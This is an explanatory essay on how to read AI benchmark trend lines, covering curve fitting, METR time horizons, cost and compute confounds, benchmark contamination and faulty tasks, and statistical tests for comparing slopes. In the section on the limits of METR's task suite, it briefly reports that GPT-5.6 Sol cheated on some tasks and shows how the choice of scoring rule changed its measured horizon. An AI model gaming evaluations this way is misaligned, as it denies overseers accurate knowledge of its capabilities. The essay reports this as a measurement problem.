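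Record scores must flatten out as they approach a ceiling, so an S-shaped curve should describe them better than a straight line. Krakauer tested this with record scores from models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science). For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-curves, the logistic and the less symmetrical Gompertz.

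A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always come closer to the points, so the comparison used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted curve gives to the observed scores. Lower values of the criterion are better, and each extra parameter adds two points.

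| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Maximum of the preferred S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

By AIC, a straight line fits GSM8K and MATH better and an S-curve fits the other three benchmarks better, but most of the margins are small. An AIC difference of d means that the worse curve has e^(−d/2) times the support of the better one. On MMLU the line trails by 1.1, so it has 58% as much support as the logistic, and on GSM8K it leads by only 0.8. The difference is clear only on MATH, where the line leads by 7.5, and on GPQA Diamond, where it trails by 12.9. The S-curve fitted to HumanEval has a maximum of 104%, which no model could score.

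Even the result for GPQA Diamond is doubtful, because AIC tends to favor complicated curves too much when there are few points. The standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of points. Krakauer's S-curves have four parameters and the line has two, and in least-squares fits the size of the scatter normally counts as one more. With eight points, the correction adds 30 to the logistic curve's AIC and only 6 to the line's, which is more than enough to reverse the difference of 12.9. With the correction applied to the whole table, the straight line has the best score on all five benchmarks.

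Scores can't rise in straight lines forever, because every such line eventually passes 100%. The correction penalises the S-curves because seven to ten points aren't enough to estimate so many parameters. Krakauer also warns that rigorous conclusions are provisional because the sample is small. With so few records, a straight line can fit well even when a benchmark is near its ceiling, and an S-curve can fit well without giving a reliable estimate of where the ceiling is.

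### Why METR uses the logarithm of time

Time horizons have a natural unit, hours of skilled human work, and no built-in maximum, but measuring progress in them still requires a choice of scale. METR estimated 50% horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. That one update added more hours than all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, but it was only a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 over the earlier period. Few people would think the comparison in hours sensibly describes how AI has developed.

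Kwa and colleagues chose the logarithm simply because it made the points lie close to a straight line. The R-squared was at least 0.96 for every version of the data and method they used. Straight lines through the hours themselves fitted poorly, as did hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity on a particular date.

They also considered curves with more parameters. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. It can always fit about as well as an ordinary exponential or better, because the ordinary exponential is nearly a special case of it, but with only 12 frontier models they expected it to overfit. Another was a logistic curve in hours, which looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early part. They considered it essentially impossible to predict a plateau without any sign of levelling off.

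So the logarithm describes the period they studied, but they don't claim that it must keep working, and they give a reason it might not. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds one, horizons will have to grow faster than exponentially before then.

Because the scale is logarithmic, one common error, misjudging all human times by the same factor, doesn't change the slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. This matters because human times depend heavily on who does the work. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

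An error that varies with the length of the task does change the slope. Kwa and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects with estimates of how long an engineer would take to fix each one. They used 3.9 minutes for tasks in the shortest category and 120 minutes for tasks in the one-to-four-hour category. When they timed people on a few of the tasks, the shortest category took 32.9 minutes on average and the one-to-four-hour category took 131.6.

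Under the estimated times, a model that progresses from the shorter tasks to the longer ones shows a 31-fold increase in task length (almost five doublings), but the measured times imply only a fourfold increase (two doublings). The trend based on the estimates had a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the low estimates for easy tasks might explain the difference. They timed only six tasks, so the size of the error is uncertain, but underestimating the easy tasks would make the doubling time too short.

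In METR's tests, the messiness of tasks seems to affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Each additional kind lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for task length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the cleaner half of those tasks. This pattern may not hold for messier work, since none of the rated tasks had more than 8 of the 16 kinds.

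### Is every doubling equally hard?

On METR's plot, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether the two steps are equally difficult for AI.

They started from a slightly simplified version of METR's method, in which an AI's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases:

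ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t.

Here α is the ability of the AI, t is the time the task takes people, and β is the same for every AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve that never slopes downwards, and estimated its shape from the data. If doubling the human time always made a task harder by the same amount, f would be a straight line.

The curve relating how long tasks take people to how difficult they are for AI models was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. A model can so go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

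A flexible curve will always follow existing data more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested their approach on tasks it hadn't seen. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. On all 12 measures of accuracy, the flexible curve did better than the straight line. So did a second version, which gives each task its own difficulty and allows for the fact that repeated attempts by the same AI tend to have the same outcome. (All attempts at a task succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, when independent attempts would have given about 60%.)

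Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. METR (2026) had said in a March note that the effect of letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans was unclear, but thought it relatively unlikely to move horizons outside those intervals.

The finding weakens the case that horizons have a natural unit, but it affects the trend line less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, directly. Once rescaled, these values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996, and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. Their explanation is that METR's method estimates each AI's position from its results on every task, and the flat stretch is only a small part of the range.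 METR's line may therefore be tracking ability in log-odds, with a label in hours that is misleading between 2 and 30 minutes.

The slope is still mostly useful for judging the pace of progress, because it describes a steady rise in one consistently defined quantity. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot. But the quantity is an ability score like the ECI's, so it depends on the same assumptions about the S-curve. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the nearly straight pattern to continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite, which take people up to 30 hours. Longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one.

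### The end of METR's ruler

Time has no maximum, but the tasks in a timed set only go up to a certain length. To establish that an AI has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, METR needs a good number of tasks about that long, including some the AI completes and some it doesn't. Such tasks are expensive to create, and people have to spend days on them to provide the human times.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and estimates at the upper end became more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, estimated times were wrong by a factor of eight for one category of task. An error of that size among the long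 tasks would affect only the newest models and would change the slope at the end of the trend line.

The next generation of models reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

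With GPT-5.6 Sol, the uncertainty became so large that the measurement broke down. OpenAI's model cheated on some of the tasks, and METR (2026) published three results in June, depending on how one treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
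| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The lowest and highest results are at least 4.6 doublings apart. At the rate of one doubling every 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025, this is more than two and a half years of progress, and the whole gap comes from the choice of scoring rule for one model. That choice would also greatly change a short trend. In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on the older suite. Between then and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol 14 months later, the doubling time is 166 days if cheating counts as failure, 83 days if METR leaves it out, and under 61 days if it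 counts as success. Estimates from two points are unreliable, but a least-squares line would also give a lot of weight to the last model.

METR judged how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was by looking at other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess a single model, but an estimate based partly on the trend can't be used to test whether the trend has continued.

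## Separating better methods from more spending and more tuning to the test

Even a perfect scale wouldn't show why scores rise. A trend line's only explanatory variable is the date, but a model from 2026 differs from a model from 2024 in many ways. Its developer used more computing power and better methods to train it, and it usually works through longer answers, which cost more to produce. The developer has probably also trained it on tasks like those in popular benchmarks, and its training data may contain some of the test questions. The slope b in the equation y = a + bt combines the effects of all these differences.

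### Leaving a variable out

Suppose a score y depends on the date t, which stands for better methods, and on x, the logarithm of what it costs to run the model on the benchmark:

y = a + bt + cx + e.

Here b is the yearly gain at constant cost, c is the gain from one more unit of x, and e is whatever remains. Cost has a time trend too, and another least-squares line can describe it:

x = p + qt + u.

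Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + cp) + (b + cq)·t + (cu + e).

An analyst who fits scores to dates alone therefore gets a slope of b + cq. Statisticians call the extra term, cq, omitted-variable bias. It is the effect of cost on scores multiplied by the yearly growth of cost, so it is zero only if either of those is zero. If the equation leaves out several variables, each adds its own product.

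A high R-squared does not rule this out. If costs rise steadily, u is small, and the points lie close to the line whether better methods or more spending raised the scores.

### The cost of running the models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) added the missing variable, the cost of running each model on a benchmark. They calculated it by multiplying each model's price per token (a word fragment, the unit in which developers charge) by the number of tokens it had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 observations of 93 models, because a model counts again whenever its price changes.

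They then fitted the log-odds of the score to time, first alone and then together with the logarithm of cost. One of their samples contains only models that offered something new for the money, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. The last column below comes from applying the formula for omitted-variable bias to the other columns. (The paper doesn't state the base of its cost logarithm, but base 10 reproduces its other results.)

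| Benchmark | Observations | Slope per year | Slope at constant cost | Gain from tenfold cost | Implied yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 12-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 | about 2-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | about 2-fold |

On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast with cost held constant as in the plain time trend. On the mathematics problems, extra spending helped more, but costs in the sample grew much more slowly, so holding cost constant lowers the slope by only 15%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, raised mathematics and coding scores without directly making answers more expensive. The coding sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, and its plain slope of 1.10 has a standard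 error of 0.57.

The GPQA result may not hold for a line fitted only to record-setting models. For the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, the slope is 1.00 with or without cost in the equation. For the five on Mock AIME, including cost raises the slope from 2.50 to 3.30 and implies that spending more lowers scores, which is hard to believe. Both samples are very small for an equation with three coefficients. Selection is also a problem, because a cheap model sets a record only if it is unusually good for its cost. The sample therefore leaves out ordinary cheap models, whose low scores would show how much spending matters.

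Even at constant cost, the slope reflects more than better methods, because a dollar buys more computing each year as hardware improves and competition lowers prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a 3-fold annual fall.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more. The paper cites an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI.

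### Training compute

The cost of an answer leaves out the cost of training the model. Ho and colleagues tried to separate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, from better software. They needed an estimate of how much compute matters that wasn't mixed up with time, and they got it from Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same data and methods, so differences within a generation should come mainly from compute. Their equation is

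C = k · ln F + m,

where C is capability, F is training compute and m is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Llama gave an average k of 0.168. With k known, they could calculate m for each frontier model and fit a line to it over time. It rose by 0.297 units a year.

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and slightly more than half of that rise would remain if training compute had stayed constant. On the ECI scale, this is about 7 of the 13 points a year. Equivalently, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

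Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain at constant compute is between 0.1 and 0.5 units, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the slope. Most of this wide range comes from uncertainty about k. Data from the first two generations of Llama imply that required compute falls 4- to 5-fold a year, while data from Llama 3.1, which has a lower k, imply a 20-fold fall. A lower k means that compute matters less, so software has to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

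Why not just put time and compute into one regression? The difficulty is that they rise together. With a second variable in the equation, the standard error of the time slope becomes

SE(b) = s / √[ (1 − r²) · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ],

where r is the correlation between time and the other variable. At a correlation of 0.95, the slope is 3.2 times less precise than it would be if the two were unrelated and the scatter were the same. Ho and colleagues ran this regression as a check. It gave a gain of 0.37 units a year at constant compute, close to their main estimate, but a 20-fold yearly fall in required compute rather than a 6-fold one.

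Comparing individual models is even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a fivefold improvement every month would compound to roughly 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a much larger share. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression includes training compute, release period and developer. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

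They then compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which alone predicts an increase of 2.9. Methods shared across the field added 0.7 and differences between developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and developer would predict, which subtracted 1.3.

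This comparison probably overstates the role of compute at the frontier. It starts from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Its compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates. The data also exclude reasoning models, which have set nearly all the recent records. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress appears less dependent on compute when they add the ten reasoning models they had left out. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is a better guide to a line through recent records, but its range is so wide that the role of compute remains largely unsettled.

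### Practice for the test

In both calculations, "software" means any improvement that compute doesn't explain, including gains from training aimed at the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that models can do very well on particular benchmarks without being better overall.

Training on questions like those in a benchmark can raise scores substantially. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 open-weight models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. An analyst separating the effects of compute and software would attribute that lead to better software. But when the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, the lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.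 They also compared the older models with and without this training and found a gap of about the original size.

This wasn't cheating, because the models had seen questions like those on the test but not necessarily the test questions themselves. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks in the study, newer models had no lead when the questions were in their usual form. They did lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, so they seem to have learned the format rather than memorised the answers.

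More recently, in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) examined variants of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that various groups had trained to reason better. The variants' reported scores averaged 27 points above the original model's. Wang and Heckel then put all the models through two short rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used one solved example. The second used the benchmark's questions without the answer key and rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost disappeared, although models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

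Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems may, however, teach mathematics, in which case the original model caught up because it got better at the subject. Wang and Heckel found that models scored about as well on questions held back from this training, which makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out a real gain in mathematical ability. Both studies also used models much smaller than those that set records.

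Ho and colleagues looked for the same problem closer to the frontier. They estimated capabilities twice, once using only benchmarks on which a major developer had reported results and once using only benchmarks on which none had. Capability scores from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences that large.

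### Faulty and leaked problems

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a software bug and the existing code, then checks the model's fix with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests were too strict. One task, for example, requires a specific function name that the description never mentions.

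Faults like these flatten a trend line as scores approach the top. If no model could pass the 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which closed 24% of the gap to 100% but 69% of the gap to 83.6%.

Leaked solutions can make a slope steeper. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of roughly which software version had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record's whole rise in those six months. But earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so leaks didn't necessarily cause the rise.

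Leaks would leave the slope unchanged if every model had seen the same answers and remembered them equally well, because the bias would be constant. OpenAI tested models from three developers, and all the models could reproduce fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. But OpenAI didn't compare older models with newer ones, so its audit doesn't show how much leaks changed the slope.

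OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. Meanwhile, the top score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

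A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but only 482 to 531 of the tasks are sound. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 to 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes, but the engineers identified this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks and the automated review in about 30. Models therefore probably also passed some tasks with overly strict tests or unstated requirements.

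Faults can't explain all of the rise on SWE-bench Pro, however. If models had failed all 249 broken tasks at the start and passed them all at the end, those tasks would account for 34 of the 57 points, and the other 23 would have come from sound tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, leaks could explain all of the 6-point rise, or strict tests could have hidden a much larger improvement.

### Progress at any price

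The right quantity for predicting what the best systems will be able to do, regardless of price, is b + cq. A developer that gets a better result by spending ten times as much on training and on each answer still has a system that can do the work.

High prices also don't last. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it will cost $100 to $200 one year later. People with ordinary budgets get the same ability after a delay, so the total rate matters to them too.

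The reply works for training compute and spending per answer, but not for leaked solutions, because remembering the fix for one bug doesn't help with a new one. Practice on test-like tasks is a mixed case because it mainly helps customers whose work resembles the test.

Extrapolating the total rate also assumes that spending will keep growing as it has. If costs tripled each year, the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier models, they would be 243 times as high after five years. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if training compute stops growing at its past rate.

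## Comparing slopes between categories of task

A single trend line combines progress on different kinds of task, as well as different causes of progress. An index with many mathematics benchmarks will rise when models get better at mathematics, even if they improve little at anything else. Anthropic and Epoch AI both publish capability indices, which differ on recent progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found no clear explanation, but guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (ones a model works through in many steps), while mathematics accounts for more of the movement at the top of Epoch's.

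Fitting one line per category avoids this mixture and shows where the best scores moved most over the period observed. The slopes support the claim that AI is progressing faster in one category than in another only if they are on the same scale and cover overlapping periods, and if both categories have similar room below the ceiling and enough record-setting models.

### The same scale

Scores on two categories of task may not be comparable even within one benchmark, because which category improved faster can depend on the scoring rule. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares the earliest and latest models it tested. Under its standard scoring rule, scores rose by 29.0 percentage points on numerical questions and 20.8 on non-numerical ones. Under a second rule, called Complete Answer scoring, they rose by 30.4 points on numerical questions and 36.2 on non-numerical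 ones.

Rescaling can also make slopes equal by construction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) scales a mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have the same scores on it as on the ECI. Both indices therefore rise by exactly 20 points in the about 14 months between those two models, so comparing their slopes over that period shows nothing about how fast AI improved at mathematics.

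Time horizons look safer, because a doubling is a doubling in any category. But the doubling time depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and this differs between categories. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI answers to text-based tasks from their occupations. They fitted the equation

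log-odds of success = α + δR + β · log₁₀ T,

where R is the model's release date in years, T is the time the task takes a person, and β is negative. At a fixed success rate, log₁₀ T rises by δ/|β| a year. Since doubling T adds 0.301 to its logarithm, the doubling time is

0.301 · |β| / δ years.

For the same yearly gain in log-odds, δ, a flatter curve therefore gives a shorter doubling time. On the workplace tasks, β was only about −0.27, and the length of task that models could complete doubled every 2.7 months. The same researchers estimated β at −1.08 from METR's data. At that slope, the same δ would have given a doubling time of 10.8 months.

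This can reverse a ranking. The workers' ratings distinguish three levels of quality for answers that need no editing, and each level can have its own trend:

| Quality of answer | Doubling time of task length | Time for failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
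| Better than an average worker's | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

Progress was fastest at the highest level of quality when measured by doubling times, but slowest there when measured by how quickly failures disappeared. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues prefer the change in success rates, because an almost flat curve of success rate against task length can have an extremely short doubling time even if it barely moves. Comparisons of horizons are also distorted if one category's horizon is passing through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

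### The same period

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 doubling times, each calculated from a least-squares line through the logarithms of the values. Six of the 12 are below.

| Series | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Data points | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring over 60% on MMLU (halving time) | 3.3 (2.5 to 5.1) | 5 | April 2022 to April 2024 |
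| Training compute of frontier models | 5.3 (5.1 to 5.5) | 47 | September 2010 to August 2024 |
| Task length at 80% success | 6.8 (6.0 to 7.8) | 32 | February 2019 to November 2025 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 (7.9 to 20.1) | 6 | January 2019 to January 2024 |
| Private investment in all AI | 27.1 (23.0 to 32.9) | 12 | January 2013 to January 2024 |
| AI patents granted | 30.4 (26.7 to 35.3) | 14 | January 2010 to January 2023 |

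All 12 series overlap for only about nine months, from April 2022 to the start of 2023. The fastest line covers two years, while the patent line covers 13 years. Investment in generative AI appears to grow more than twice as fast as investment in AI overall, but the overall series starts six years earlier, which may account for some of the difference.

The choice of period alone can change a doubling time a lot. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, according to the figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If two categories of task both followed this trend, but one was measured over the first period and the other over the second, the second would appear to be progressing 50% faster. The longer trend also joins old estimates to new ones, because METR didn't retest its pre-2023 models on the enlarged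 set of tasks.

O'Neill and colleagues also filtered their series before choosing the 12. They kept a fit only if the series was growing, R-squared was at least 0.5 and the interval wasn't too wide, which left 158 of 298. This filter is reasonable for illustrating exponential growth but would be poor for comparing categories, because a category in which progress had stalled would probably be excluded.

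### Room to improve and enough records

A category with scores near the maximum will have a shallow slope however capable the models are. On the business benchmark, the latest step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, added only 2.3 points under standard scoring, which the paper attributes to scores approaching the maximum. Economics, accounting and finance gained between 28 and 32 points over the whole period, partly because GPT-4 Turbo scored so low in them.

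Ceilings also hide differences in level. RedMonk (2026) plotted the scores of open and closed models on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. By late 2024, an open DeepSeek model had effectively matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. Scores that close to the maximum can't show whether the two models were equally good at mathematics.

Scores are also much better documented in some categories than in others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which gathers historical scores on a large collection of benchmarks, describes mathematics and software engineering as the areas with the most closely tracked benchmarks and the most frequent updates. Other areas have fewer historical scores and fewer directly comparable reports. Agent benchmarks have the further problem that the websites and software tools the agents use keep changing. The steepest published slopes therefore tend to be in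 categories where developers have been competing for the top score. In other categories, missing scores make it hard to tell whether progress has been slow or the category has been neglected.

### A high level is not a steep slope

*Think Fast* (June 2026) fits separate time-horizon trends for four categories of task that models answer without writing out their reasoning. The doubling times range from 246 days for mathematics and science to 387 days for language and reasoning. Both fall within the interval of 167 to 691 days for the paper's main trend, which covers all tasks together.

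The paper also notes that a higher level does not imply a steeper slope. In the equation y = a + bt, the level depends on a as well as b. Models may be able to complete long tasks in one category because they were already good at it when the series began, even if they have improved slowly since. In a category with short horizons, they may be improving faster and catching up.

WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, seems to be an example of this. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives GPT-4 a horizon of 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 37.7 hours, an increase of 6.6 doublings. On METR's tasks, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours between the same two models, or 7.5 doublings. WeirdML horizons were longer but grew more slowly, falling from six times METR's for GPT-4 to about three times for Claude Opus 4.6.

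The absolute time horizons for WeirdML aren't very reliable, because language models estimated how long the tasks would take people. An error by a constant factor wouldn't affect the slope, though. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains at different absolute horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Testing the difference

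WeirdML's slope looks lower than METR's, but both are estimates. The usual test divides the difference between two slopes by its standard error:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If the true slopes are equal and the estimates are independent, z will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. With only a handful of models in each category, the cut-off should come from the t distribution, which gives a value higher than 1.96.

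It is best to compare categories by slope rather than doubling time, because doubling times have lopsided intervals. In the full list by O'Neill and colleagues, for example, private investment in AI robotics doubles every 9.5 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 21.9. In doublings per year, the estimate is 1.26, with a symmetric interval from 0.55 to 1.97.

A least-squares line through the ten horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, dated to the nearest month, has a slope of 2.46 doublings a year and a standard error of 0.14. METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 is 2.79 doublings a year. Its 95% interval of 107 to 161 days implies a standard error of roughly 0.29. Then

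z = (2.79 − 2.46) / √(0.29² + 0.14²) ≈ 1.0.

A difference this large would not be surprising even if the two slopes were the same. It also depends on the estimate for GPT-4, the earliest model. GPT-4's WeirdML horizon has an interval from 4 to 51 minutes, and using 4 minutes would raise the WeirdML slope to 3.1 doublings a year, above METR's.

Checking whether the 95% intervals overlap is a common substitute for this test, but it can mislead. When the two slopes have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only if the slopes are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the test requires a difference of only 2.8 standard errors. Two slopes can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

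Two slopes also don't necessarily differ just because one is significantly different from zero and the other isn't. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues report how steeply success falls with task length in 22 job families. These slopes are against task length rather than time, but the test is the same. The slope is −0.24 for community and social service, with a standard error of 0.11, and −0.10 for transportation, with a standard error of 0.14. Only the first is significant. The difference between them is 0.14, with a standard error of 0.18, so there is little evidence that the two slopes differ.

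### When both lines use the same models

The formula for z assumes that errors in the two slopes are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same models appear in both categories. An unusually good model for its date will tend to lie above both lines. If the errors in the two slopes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂).

A positive ρ makes it smaller. Ignoring the overlap then makes the test too cautious, and real differences between categories can go unnoticed.

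The correlation could be large. After removing the linear time trend from a set of benchmark scores, Krakauer found that a single common factor still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. For five equally correlated benchmarks, 77% would imply a correlation of about 0.7 between any two. Using 0.7 in the comparison of WeirdML and METR raises z from 1.0 to about 1.5, which is still not significant. The true correlation between those slopes is probably lower, because part of the uncertainty in METR's slope comes from its choice of tasks, and WeirdML uses different tasks.

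A more direct method is to take every model with scores in both categories, subtract one score from the other, and fit a line to the differences over time. The slope of that line is exactly b₁ − b₂, and anything that raised or lowered both of a model's scores by the same amount cancels out. But this requires the same list of models in both categories, and the record-setting models usually differ between them. This paired test therefore compares how fast the models on a common list improved in each category, rather than how fast the two frontiers moved.

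Four categories make six pairs, and people naturally notice the pair whose slopes are furthest apart. A simple correction for this is to require a z of about 2.6 for any one pair.

In *Think Fast*, the slope is 1.48 doublings per year for mathematics, the fastest of the four categories, and 0.94 for language, the slowest, a difference of 0.54. If the interval for the main trend is a 95% interval, that trend has a standard error of about 0.42. The category slopes are probably no more precise, since each is based on fewer tasks. If all four categories had the same true slope and their estimates had independent errors of that size, the fastest and slowest estimates would differ by 0.87 on average. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, the average difference would be 0.48. The gap between mathematics and language is therefore about what one would expect if there were no real difference,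 so these slopes are weak evidence that mathematics is improving faster, though it may well be.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The same comparison applies to kinds of model. Analysts often treat open-weight and closed models as two categories, and they usually describe the gap between them in months (the horizontal distance between the trend lines) rather than in points (the vertical distance).

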